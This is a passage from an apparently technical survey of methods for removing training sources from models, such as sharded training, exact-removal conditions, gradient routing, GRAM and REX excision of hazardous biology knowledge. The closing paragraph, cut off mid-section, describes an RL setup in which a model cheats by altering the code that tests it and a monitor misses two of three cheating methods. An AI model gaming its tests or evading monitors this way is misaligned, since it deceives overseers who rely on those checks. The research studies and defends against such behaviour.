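| ScaLearn (2023) | Frozen pretrained network; a readout for each target | An adapter and its scaling factors | The sum has one term fewer | No |
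| FlexOlmo (2025) | Frozen public model, including its attention layers | A feedforward expert in every layer and its router rows | The next-ranked expert takes any free place | Yes, by the softmax |

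## When is switching a component off the same as never having trained on the source?

Switching off a DEMix expert gave a model that was close to one retrained without that expert's domain, but not the same. In some designs, switching off a component gives exactly the model that training without its source would have produced. Someone trying to protect a target task can then compute a source's leave-one-out score by switching off its component and evaluating the result. However, that score is for a model built from separate components, and could differ for a model trained on all the sources together.

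### What "the same" means

The starting weights and the order of the data vary between training runs, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires that training on some data and then unlearning it produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same standard for exact unlearning and warns that a model's refusal to answer does not establish removal.

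Murata, Takida and colleagues, in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, hold the randomness fixed instead. Let $\mathcal{D}_S$ be the data of a set of sources $S$. A building procedure turns the data into a model,

$$M_S = \mathcal{A}_H(\mathcal{D}_S; \xi),$$

where $H$ collects everything that stays the same whichever sources take part, such as the pretrained base model and the training settings, and $\xi$ is the randomness of the build. The model generates an image $\mathrm{Gen}_M(c, z)$ from an input $c$, such as a prompt, and a noise sample $z$. Now take out a removal set $B$. Running the procedure again on the remaining data, with the same $\xi$, gives the rebuilt model $M_{S\setminus B}$. Switching off the components of $B$ gives another model, $\widetilde{M}_{S\setminus B}$. Removal is exact if, for every $S$, $B$ and $\xi$,

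$$\mathrm{Gen}_{\widetilde{M}_{S\setminus B}}(c,z) = \mathrm{Gen}_{M_{S\setminus B}}(c,z) \quad \text{for all } c \text{ and } z.$$

The model with the component switched off must produce the same image as a model never trained on the source, for every prompt and noise sample. This is stricter than requiring the two models to produce the same mix of images overall. Their internal weights may differ.

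### Sharded training

Privacy laws in Europe and California let people ask a company to erase their data, and retraining a model after every request is expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce this retraining. SISA splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each in isolation, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A deletion request affects one shard, so only that shard's model needs retraining. Each shard is also divided into slices, which are added to training one at a time. SISA saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can restart from the last save made before the deleted item was added. With $K$ shards and $R$ slices, the best-case speed-up for a single request is $(R+1)K/2$.

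With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled a series of requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining on one simple dataset and 2.45 times faster on another, and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet it was only 1.36 times faster, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Models trained on small shards of a hard task are weak, and voting only partly makes up for it. Starting from pretrained models reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.

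If a whole shard is one source, the operator can remove it without retraining by dropping that shard's model from the vote. This works only if the voting rule was not also trained on that data. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a controller to weight each model's vote, but judged the gain in accuracy too modest to justify retraining the controller whenever someone withdrew data it had learned from.

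SISA's guarantee also assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the model first, but an operator searching for a harmful source always looks first. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the guarantee to deletions chosen after looking at the model, provided that the builder selects the shards independently of one another. Murata and colleagues' definition also covers this case, because the match must hold for every removal set, however the operator chose it.

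### Three conditions for exact removal

Murata and colleagues prove that removal is exact for any model that meets three conditions:

- Fixed shared settings. The same $H$ serves every set of sources, down to each constant in the formula that combines the components.
- Source-local construction. The component $C_g$ of source $g$ depends only on that source's data, on $H$, and on random numbers derived from the source's name. Without this rule for random numbers, taking out one source could change the numbers that the others receive.
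- Generation from the remaining sources alone. The output is a fixed function $\Phi_H$ of the components that are present, the input and the noise. It must work for any set of sources, including none, and must not depend on their order or read anything left over from a removed source.

The proof compares the switched-off model with the rebuilt one. Both use the same $H$. Each remaining component is identical in the two, because nothing from the removed sources went into building it. Both models therefore compute

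$$\Phi_H\big(\{(g, C_g)\}_{g \in S\setminus B};\, c, z\big),$$

which is the same function of the same arguments, so the images are the same.

While it runs, the model can still compare the components, rank them or rescale their weights against each other, provided that it does so again after a removal. It can rescale the remaining weights to total 1 or leave them as they are. Either choice is exact if a model rebuilt without the source would follow the same rule.

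The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A design that breaks one of them may still have another exact removal procedure, and retraining without the source always works.

### How the conditions fail

The cow detector's offset of +1.5 is a shared part that learned from every source. A detector trained without scenery would have had no reason to learn that offset, so switching scenery off does not produce the same model. DEMix has this problem on a larger scale, because its attention layers train on all eight domains. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the model "(partially) disentangled" and describing the removal of an expert as simulating the removal of its domain.

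In AdapterFusion and ScaLearn, the shared fusion layer, scaling factors and readout are trained with every adapter present, so switching one adapter off is not the same as never having trained on its source. Murata and colleagues show that removal stays exact if a fixed rule recomputes a shared quantity from the remaining components and from data that doesn't depend on the sources. By the same reasoning, refitting a readout from scratch on the target data, with a fixed procedure, gives the same readout as if the source had never been included. Refitting the readout therefore comes closer here to never having trained on the source than changing only the switches does.

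A router trained on all the sources breaks the condition on generation, because a removed source still influences how the router weights the others. FlexOlmo meets the conditions as long as the developer skips the optional router tuning. Murata and colleagues did not measure how much difference the tuning makes when an operator later removes an expert.

Coefficients fitted jointly to several sources cause the same problem. For example, someone combining a character's adapter with an artist's adapter might tune the strength of each on images of both. Murata and colleagues tried this on eight prompts. When they removed a source from a tuned pair and kept the old coefficients, the result differed from the rebuilt model in all 24 cases, but when they removed a source outside the pair, it matched in all eight cases.

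### Does Branch-Train-Merge guarantee removal?

Li and colleagues make the strongest claim, for Branch-Train-Merge, which trains a complete language model, or expert, for each domain. They write that removing an expert "guarantees the associated data will be fully ablated". They later add that this holds only if the seed model's training text did not include the domain. In their main experiments it did, so the seed model was a shared part that had learned from every source.

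Even with a clean seed, growing the collection in rounds breaks source-local construction, because later experts start from averages of earlier ones. In Li and colleagues' largest experiment, 56 of the 64 experts started this way.

The weights that combine the experts are another problem because they depend on a fixed prior. Li and colleagues compute this prior by running all the experts on 100 sample texts and averaging how strongly each text points to each expert. A simplified example with three experts, two texts and a plain average shows the problem.

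| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Text 2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Prior after dropping A and rescaling | – | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Prior if A had never existed | – | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Without A, the first text's weights are 0.90 for B and 0.10 for C. Averaging these with the second text's weights gives 0.55 and 0.45. The rebuilt model favors B, while the model that only rescales the old prior favors C. Statistics pooled over all the sources can be wrong in this way even when every component is completely separate.

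This last problem is easy to fix, because recomputing the prior with the remaining experts needs no training. With a clean seed, a single round of experts and a recomputed prior, the guarantee holds for the data assigned to the removed expert. It does not cover copies of the same text in other domains, and Li and colleagues note that the effect of removing an expert may depend on such overlap.

### The test on an image generator

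Giving all components equal weight meets the conditions but can make a poor model. Murata and colleagues tested whether a model can adapt these weights to each prompt, generate well and still allow exact removal. They started from SDXL, a pretrained image generator, and trained one LoRA adapter for each of nine synthetic sources. Four sources were virtual artists, each with a distinct style and three of six subjects, so that two artists covered each subject. The other five were invented characters. The main test prompts named a character and a scene that two of the artists covered, but no artist. An image counted as a success if it showed the right character in the style of one of those two artists.

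Their basic method, Relevance Soup, divides the prompt into units: the whole prompt, single words and pairs of words. Each source $g$ computes a relevance $r_g(u)$, which measures how much better unit $u$ fits its own captions than a fixed set of general ones. If $n$ sources are switched on, the share of source $g$ in that unit is

$$\frac{r_g(u)}{r_1(u) + r_2(u) + \cdots + r_n(u) + w_0},$$

and the source's adapter gets the largest share that it wins in any unit. The constant $w_0$, which they set to 30, reserves a share that no adapter takes. If two artists have relevances of 90 and 30 for a scene, for example, they get 0.6 and 0.2. Without the first artist, the second gets $30/60 = 0.5$.

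They then added two refinements. One stops a source that already matches a narrow phrase, such as a character's name, from also competing for the whole prompt. The other drops conflicting weight changes during the first half of the generation steps. The table gives the share of 720 images with both the correct character and the correct style.

| Method | Success | Meets the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
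| Equal weights | 0.00 | Yes |
| A language model assigns sources to keywords | 0.26 | Yes |
| Relevance Soup | 0.50 | Yes |
| Relevance Soup with both refinements | 0.64 | Yes |
| One adapter trained on all the data | 0.21 | No |

So exact removal didn't reduce quality here, but the gap between 0.64 and 0.21 probably overstates the method's advantage. The single adapter had the same rank as each of the nine separate ones, so it had far less capacity than the nine combined. Murata and colleagues tried 18 versions of the single adapter, with different seeds, training lengths and captions, and the best scored 0.36. They also chose the refinements partly by looking at results on these test prompts. On new prompts, the refined method scored 0.58 and plain Relevance Soup scored 0.44.

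One test of exactness made three removals for each of 24 prompts and compared the resulting images with those from a model assembled in a separate process from the remaining components. All 72 matched bit for bit, for each of seven ways of combining the components. The test reused the remaining adapters without retraining them, so it checks only the combining step. The adapters themselves should carry no influence from the removed source, because each one trained only on its own source's data.

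When the same adapters used a jointly trained selector, switching off a source was not the same as never having trained on it. The selector was a simple classifier trained on the captions of all nine sources to predict which source a phrase belonged to. After a removal, the team either dropped that source from the selector's outputs or retrained the selector without it. The two versions gave different weights for every image. When the removed source had nothing to do with the prompt, their images differed by 0.026 on average, on a distance computed by a vision model. Removing such a source from Relevance Soup changed the images by only 0.019, so the error is larger than the effect that someone measuring the source's influence would be looking for. It would still be hard to notice in any one picture, since two different noise samples give a distance of about 0.17.

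### When two sources teach the same thing

Leave-one-out scores can miss the harm done by two near copies. To study this, Murata and colleagues added near copies, which they call twins, of two of the characters. On 181 prompts that named a twinned character, the model drew it correctly 75 percent of the time with all sources on. This changed to 73 or 76 percent with one twin off, depending on which, and fell to zero with both off.

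Removing one twin was exact, and the capability survived. A model built without that twin would still have learned the character from the other, so a surviving capability doesn't prove that a removal failed.

The twins also show the difference between deleting a component and rerunning the rule for combining components. If the operator deletes one twin's adapter but keeps the weights computed when both were present, the model draws the character only 3 percent of the time, instead of about 75 percent, because the surviving twin keeps the small weight it had beside its copy. This test would make each twin seem indispensable. When one of the artists was removed, 66 percent of previously successful prompts still succeeded if the model recomputed the weights, and 37 percent if it kept the old ones. For sources unrelated to the prompt, the two procedures gave different verdicts in only 2 percent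 of cases.

### Exact removal by subtraction

Keeping a component for every source takes a lot of storage when there are hundreds of them. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, keep only their sum. They fine-tune a pretrained model $M_0$ separately on each task $c$ and compute its task vector $\tau_c$, the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. The merged model is $M_0 + \bar\tau$, where $\bar\tau$ is the sum of all the task vectors. Removing task $u$ means subtracting its vector:

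$$\bar\tau - \tau_u = \sum_{c \ne u} \tau_c.$$

Because the separate vectors are discarded, recovering $\tau_u$ requires training on task $u$ again. That run must reproduce the original weights exactly, which requires the original data and the same random seeds, software and hardware. It still takes far less computation than retraining on all the other tasks. Removing 500 tasks one after another takes 499 single-task training runs this way, compared with the equivalent of about 125,000 with joint training.

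A plain sum of many task vectors works badly. With 200 tasks from a question-answering dataset, the merged model did no better than the pretrained one. Other researchers had improved merging by giving each task a mask, a list of which weight changes to apply when serving that task. But those masks depend on the merged model, and therefore on every task, so removing one task would mean training on all the others again. In a method called SIFT-Masks, Kuo and colleagues draw a random sign for each weight before any training and allow each task to change the weight only in that direction. Each task's mask then marks the weights that task changed, so it depends on no other task. SIFT-Masks reached 99 percent on the question-answering dataset. Murata and colleagues find that its design meets their conditions.

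As Kuo and colleagues removed more tasks, performance on the remaining ones rose because fewer vectors interfered with each other in the sum. This is some evidence that exact removal can help a harmed task, although the harm here came from adding the vectors together, not from anything misleading in the removed data. When the tasks were very similar, as with questions from the programming site StackOverflow, merging could not match a single model trained on all the data.

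### What exactness does not promise

Exact removal can leave a bad model, because the model built without the source might have been bad too. A model that allows exact removal can also suffer from negative transfer. In a second experiment, Murata and colleagues had models fill in the hidden parts of cabinet pictures, with two sources for door designs and one for a leg design. The model used a source for 20 of the 24 pictures that needed none, and its success rate on those 24 was 0.21, compared with 0.81 for the base model. Switching off all three sources would restore the base model, which would raise the success rate on these pictures to 0.81 but lower it from 0.47 to 0.05 on pictures that needed two sources.

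Exactness also does not cover what the base model learned in pretraining. If an artist's pictures were in SDXL's pretraining data, switching off that artist's adapter does not remove what SDXL learned from them. Kuo and colleagues state the same limit for their method, which cannot remove pretraining data. If the harm to a target task comes from the base model, an operator cannot undo it by switching off components.

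"Never having trained on the source" can mean that the builder left the source out but kept the old settings, or that the builder also tuned the settings without it. Both versions are exact. Murata and colleagues chose constants such as $w_0$ once, using prompts that involved all the sources. When they repeated the choice after each of 17 removals from the text-to-image model, the constants changed in three cases. For the cabinets, a similar setting changed in four of six cases.

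### Close to retraining, for millions of sources

Exact removal requires that no source improve what the model learns from another, which rules out much of the benefit of multi-task learning. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gives up exactness to keep that benefit. Each feedforward layer of its models, called NULLs, has some neurons that are active for all text and a larger pool of neurons called sinks. Each source uses a small, fixed selection of the sinks. A random-number generator seeded with the source's name picks the selection, so the model needs no list of assignments. To remove a source, the operator stops using its selection.

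Training tends to store a fact that only one source contains in that source's sinks, although nothing forces it to. The shared neurons receive updates from every source, and these interfere with storing the fact. The sinks receive far fewer competing updates, so they learn it first, which removes the error that would have trained the shared neurons on it.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. Each sink therefore served about 75,000 articles, and two articles had on average 1.25 sinks in common. The shared sinks violate source-local construction and the shared neurons violate the condition on fixed settings, so removal cannot be exact. When the team switched off an article's sinks and used those of the most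 similar article instead, the model lost facts that only the removed article contained and kept those that other articles shared. On average, the results closely matched those of a model retrained without the articles. In smaller experiments, the gap between switching off and retraining widened slightly as sources shared more of their sinks, which suggests that some knowledge had leaked into the shared neurons.

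They also tested recovery by briefly fine-tuning models on the removed source, the seven Harry Potter books, to see whether the capability was absent or only suppressed. With its sinks off, the model relearned the text about as slowly as one that had never seen the books. A standard model that had unlearned them by gradient-based training recovered within ten steps. The design caused no measurable loss on four general benchmarks, where the average score was 0.560, against 0.555 for an ordinary model of the same size.

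*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) takes a related approach, storing what is specific to each training example in a memory from which the operator can delete keys. It also offers test results but no formal guarantee. A small average gap may be good enough for repairing a target task, but the NULLs experiments measured what the model forgot and what it kept, and did not include a task that a source had harmed. The operator must also define the sources before training. If the harmful material is spread thinly over thousands of articles, no single selection of sinks corresponds to it.

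## Can sources be kept apart inside one model trained on all of them?

In the NULLs, every source updates the shared neurons. A stricter approach, gradient routing, specifies which weights each piece of training data may change. It needs labels for the source of each piece, and it has to be applied during training.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. A network learns by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to find how much each value inside the network contributed to it. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this calculation by masks that depend on the training example. If $v$ is a value in the network and each $u$ is a value computed directly from it, the routed derivative of the loss $L$ on example $z_i$ is

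$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}.$$

A mask $\alpha$ of 1 gives ordinary training, while a mask of 0 stops the example from changing any weights through that connection. The masks affect only the backward pass, so every example still passes through the whole network, unlike in DEMix.

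In their main language experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on simple children's stories. They treated all stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total, as the source to remove. They added neurons to some layers. On selected words in the woodland stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons, possibly below zero, so that most of the learning went into the added ones. After training, they deleted the added neurons and fine-tuned the model very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage from the deletion.

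The obvious alternative is data filtering, or training a model without the unwanted source. When every woodland story was labeled, filtering gave the most durable removal. When some labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on woodland stories more than filtering did. Filtering misses the unlabeled woodland stories, so the model learns from them like any others.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. The labeled stories give the extra neurons features that are useful for the whole topic. Unlabeled woodland stories also pass through these neurons, which already predict part of the text correctly, so there is less error left to train the same features elsewhere. DEMix did not show this effect in their tests, because its woodland expert was inactive on unlabeled stories. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single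 position in the model's internal vectors, and Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also became associated with that position.

Switching off the routed part of this early version lowered performance on the other stories, and the drop grew as the team routed more data. They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 virology terms to a set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biosecurity-related text and by 1.94 on general web text, because the rest of the model had come to depend on them, the same co-adaptation problem as before. The removal became selective only after the remaining weights were trained further, with a short repair on general text and a little retraining on the removed topic. The increases were then 0.18 on biosecurity-related text and 0.03 on general text.

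### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this dependence with selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserved a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the source they wanted to remove, and treated the training text in three ways.

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the removable source | Whole network | Only the reserved weights |
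| Labeled as other material | Reserved weights set to zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | All weights |

The other weights are thus trained to work without the reserved ones. SGTM also masks the gradients of the weights, whereas the earlier version masked the signals passing between layers. That disturbed the training of weights in earlier layers and still let some unwanted updates through.

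The main test was to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter that left out biology articles and a strict one that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty, the share of training compute an ordinary model could skip and still reach the same loss. A penalty of 99 percent means the model does as well as an ordinary one trained with 1 percent of the compute.

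On biology, the penalty was 99 percent for SGTM and 95 to 96 percent for the filters. On the related subjects, it was 38 percent for SGTM, 7 percent for the weak filter and 67 percent for the strict one. So SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter did and kept more knowledge of the related subjects. On general topics, SGTM's penalty was 5 percent, while the filtered models did better than the ordinary one because they used the freed compute to train on more general articles.

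These filters kept or dropped whole documents, and better ones exist. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens. This suppressed the topic as well as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, it slowed learning of the topic by a factor of 7,000. They also found that filtering can work despite wrong labels if pretraining uses enough compute. SGTM's advantage over a good token filter is therefore unproven.

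SGTM has a clearer advantage when labels are missing. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. With the reserved weights switched off, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 percent of the unlabeled material had leaked into the other weights. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these models is very small.

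The Wikipedia model would work poorly as a switch, though, because it never learned biology properly. Even with the reserved weights on, its compute penalty on the subject was 85 percent. A looser version, which let biology text update the embeddings and some other shared weights, had a penalty of 30 percent with the reserved weights on and 88 percent with them off. An operator who wants to use a source for some targets and remove it for others would need something like the looser version.

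### The recovery test

A high loss on removed material may mean only that the capability is suppressed. A recovery test, like the one with the Harry Potter books, measures how quickly the capability returns during brief fine-tuning on that material. The proper comparison is a model that never trained on the source, since that model will also learn from the fine-tuning. If the model with the source switched off recovers much faster, the capability was only suppressed. If both models take about the same time, the remaining weights did not detectably speed up relearning.

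Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text until the models matched an ordinary model on biology. The SGTM and strictly filtered models each took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered model took 325. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of unwanted text, took 50 steps.

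A model may also relearn slowly because it is worse at everything. SGTM started with a higher loss on general topics than the filtered models, so the team repeated the test with filtered models stopped earlier in training, when their general loss was about as high. In this comparison, SGTM recovered biology in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model. Its loss fell faster than that model's at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was easier to recover than the total number of steps implies.

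The result holds only for the fine-tuning data and budget that the testers chose, because any capable model can learn the material eventually. Slow relearning also doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether training can use unwanted data to make a model harder to fine-tune on that topic than a filtered model. Such a model could relearn slowly in a recovery test even though it had trained on the source. The test doesn't cover information that a user supplies in a prompt.

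### GRAM: a switch for each source

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several sources in one model. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large core block, which is always on, and a small module for each removable source. The output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

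where $E_1$ is the core block, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each switch $m_i$ is 0 or 1. The core's switch $m_1$ is always 1. This is the same kind of sum as in the cow detector, and nothing rescales the other terms when a module is off. There is no learned router. During training the data labels set the switches, and afterwards the operator does.

Two probabilities control how separate the sources are:

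- An auxiliary batch contains text from one removable source. The core and that source's module are both on, and the module always learns from the batch. The core weights, which include the attention layers and embeddings, learn from it only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$.
- A core batch contains general text. The core always learns from it. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too, so the core gets used to working both with and without modules.

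If both probabilities were zero, text from the removable sources would never influence the core, so switching off a module would in principle meet the conditions for exact removal. Higher values allow more shared learning but make removal approximate.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. They record how the loss of an ordinary model, trained on all the data, falls during training. If $L_i(s)$ is that model's loss on dataset $i$ after $s$ steps, and $\ell(M, D_i)$ is the final loss of model $M$ on dataset $D_i$, then

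$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D_i)\big)}{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{BL}}, D_i)\big)},$$

where $M_{\text{BL}}$ is the ordinary model. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology papers reaches 2.5 after 6,000. A model that finishes with a loss of 2.5 on those papers then has a compute ratio of 0.6. A ratio near 1 is good for text the operator wants to keep, and a low ratio shows removal.

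The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of them removable. Each filtered model was trained separately on the core stories, either alone or with one of the four removable topics. The main GRAM model used $p_{\text{as}} = 0.3$, and the table also gives results for GRAM models at the two extremes of $p_{\text{as}}$. All three GRAM models used $p_{\text{cr}} = 0.5$.

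| Method | Core | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, $p_{\text{as}} = 0$ | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, $p_{\text{as}} = 0.3$ | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, $p_{\text{as}} = 1$ | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At $p_{\text{as}} = 0.3$, GRAM comes within 0.02 of filtering in every column. The ratio for a removed topic is still 0.77 because children's stories share most of their language whatever they are about, and a model that never saw the topic scores almost the same. The lower ratio at $p_{\text{as}} = 0$ probably reflects a weaker model as much as better removal, since the core score is lower too. Applying an unlearning method to the ordinary model after training gave a ratio of 0.84 on the removed topics, which rose to 0.98 in the recovery test.

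Co-adaptation appeared at both extremes of the other probability, the chance that a core batch uses a module. When no core batch used a module, the core scored 0.98 alone but only 0.87 with a module on. When every core batch used one, the core's score fell to 0.79 with all modules off. Probabilities between 0.4 and 0.8 gave scores of about 0.93 whether modules were on or off. So a switch works well in both positions only if the rest of the model has trained with the module both on and off.

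The number of sources mattered less. With the same amount of text split among 4 to 20 removable topics, the core stayed at about 0.88 and the topics that were kept stayed at about 0.9. Removal became slightly weaker as each topic's share of the text shrank.

### Real documents and larger models

The second experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four removable sources were Lisp code, which stood in for a specialized private codebase, and papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Each source had only about 40 million tokens. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on the core text, the sources kept and the sources removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five models in the comparison, while GRAM needed one.

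In a simpler method, Roland and colleagues trained a model on the core text alone, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each source. Because the frozen weights were never trained on the sources, switching an adapter off leaves no trace of its source. This method matched GRAM on the 800-million-parameter test with the same training compute, although the small amount of data per source favored the adapters. On the children's stories, its core score was lower, at 0.84 against GRAM's 0.94.

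GRAM did better than LoRA adapters when several sources were on together. Virology performance stayed about the same when GRAM's other three modules were also on, but adding the other LoRA adapters lowered scores in every category. This matters when searching for the best set of sources to remove, because with four switches, 11 of the 16 combinations leave at least two sources on. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine so well even though they were never all on at once during training.

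GRAM also had an advantage when half the training data had no labels. It turned on every module and updated all the weights for unlabeled text. Filtering and the LoRA method had to treat unlabeled text as core text, so they trained the core on some of the material they were meant to keep out. In models with 400 million parameters, the compute ratio on removed sources was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both other methods. Core scores were 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. Absorption is the likely explanation for GRAM's advantage, but the team had to resize the core and modules to get this result and did not test the mechanism directly.

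Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data with model size, to see whether removal still works in larger models. They kept virology and removed the other three sources. As the models grew, the ratio on the removed sources fell for filtering, GRAM and LoRA, while the core score changed little. The researchers suggest that small models improve mostly by learning general language patterns, which are also in the core text, and that more of a large model's progress on a subject comes from text about that subject.

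The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did better on virology than the trend predicted. Its training combined gradients in a new way but kept the extra sampling of removable sources that was meant to compensate for a weakness in the smaller GRAM models' procedure. In a check at 200 million parameters, the new procedure raised the ratio on kept sources from 0.75 to 1.11 and left removal unchanged. The high score at 5 billion therefore probably results from the training settings rather than model size.

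None of these tests included a source that harmed the core. In the story experiment, models trained without some of the topics did slightly worse on core stories than the model trained on everything, so those topics had caused no damage that switching them off could undo. The experiments also measured only loss, and the models had not yet been instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning could strengthen or weaken the separation.

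### REX: moving knowledge after pretraining

SGTM and GRAM have to start from an untrained network. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduce REX, which creates removable parts in mixture-of-experts models that are already pretrained. REX is designed to gather knowledge from a collection of hazardous text into a few new experts. They tested it on three models, for biology and cybersecurity.

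The first step is expansion. For each expert $i$ in a layer, REX counts how often the router selects it on hazardous text and on general text, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{general}}.$$

It copies the eight experts with the largest differences and adds the copies to the layer as removable experts. It also weakens the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would have competed with the copies for hazardous text, and setting them to zero would have severely damaged general ability.

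The model then trains on both kinds of text, with its attention layers and other shared weights frozen. Of the experts, hazardous text can update only the removable ones, and general text only the originals. A second mask also stops the router from selecting the removable experts on general text, so the originals must process it without them. In four of the six tests, the removable experts had a learning rate of zero. The knowledge moved in those tests because REX had copied the experts, weakened the originals and redirected the router.

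Two additional losses train the router. The first, called the mass loss, depends on $z$, the average share of routing weight that goes to the removable experts. With the settings used in most tests, it is

$$6\max(0,\ 0.75 - z) \quad \text{for hazardous text}, \qquad \max(0,\ z - 0.02) \quad \text{for general text}.$$

It is zero if hazardous text sends at least three quarters of its weight to the removable experts and general text sends at most 2 percent. But an expert can make the selection with a tiny weight. The rank loss prevents this on general text by requiring the highest score $h_{\max}$ of any removable expert to stay at least $\delta$ below $s_K$, the lowest score among the original experts that would be selected:

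$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\big).$$

After this training, the operator can delete the removable experts and their router rows, a step Jin and colleagues call excision. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and the frozen weights, so they follow excision with a light RMU cleanup that changes some of the remaining experts.

The best-known result is for biology in Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters. The original model scored 82.4 percent on MMLU and 83.2 percent on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent.

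| Stage | WMDP-Bio, experts on | WMDP-Bio, experts removed | MMLU, experts on | MMLU, experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After moving the knowledge | 81.8 | 62.9 | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| After cleanup | 80.8 | 32.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| After 250 million tokens of fine-tuning | 81.7 | 42.8 | 80.7 | 78.7 |

After the cleanup (second row), removing the experts lowers WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and MMLU by 2.9. Before the cleanup, removing them lowered WMDP-Bio by only 18.9 points, so most of the drop depends on retraining other weights. Putting the experts back restores the WMDP-Bio score to 80.8, which ordinary unlearning does not allow. The cleaned model without the experts scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original model. The loss was concentrated in biology and health, where scores fell from 86.9 to 66.9, while the average for other subjects fell from 81.7 to 79.0.

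Jin and colleagues also checked whether removing other experts would have had the same effect. They removed eight randomly chosen original experts per layer from another model, Intern-S2, before cleanup, and repeated this five times. WMDP-Bio averaged 78.9, almost the same as the 79.4 with no experts removed. Removing the eight designated experts lowered it to 64.3, and MMLU was about 82 in both cases. The number of experts removed therefore does not explain the drop. However, the designated experts also handled far more of the biology text, so a stricter control would have removed original experts that handled as much of the text on some other subject.

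After further training (third row), the WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4 to 42.8 with REX. The best of nine unlearning methods on this test, RMU applied to the original model, went from 44.1 to 78.3 on the same fine-tuning data. But Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX model with its removable experts attached, so the experts could absorb new biology knowledge, and removed them afterwards. When they removed the experts before fine-tuning, the score reached 63.0. That figure is more relevant to a model that other people can download and train, because they would not have the removable experts.

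Fine-tuning undid RMU's suppression even though the data left out life science. The test did not retrain models on the removed material, so it remains unknown how quickly a REX model would relearn biology from biology text.

### Removing a behavior and keeping the task

Most of this research measures what the model loses after removal and checks that its other abilities have not fallen much. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, also measured whether the model got better at the task it was meant to learn. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code, but it could cheat by changing the code that tested its answers. A monitor detected one way of cheating but missed two others.

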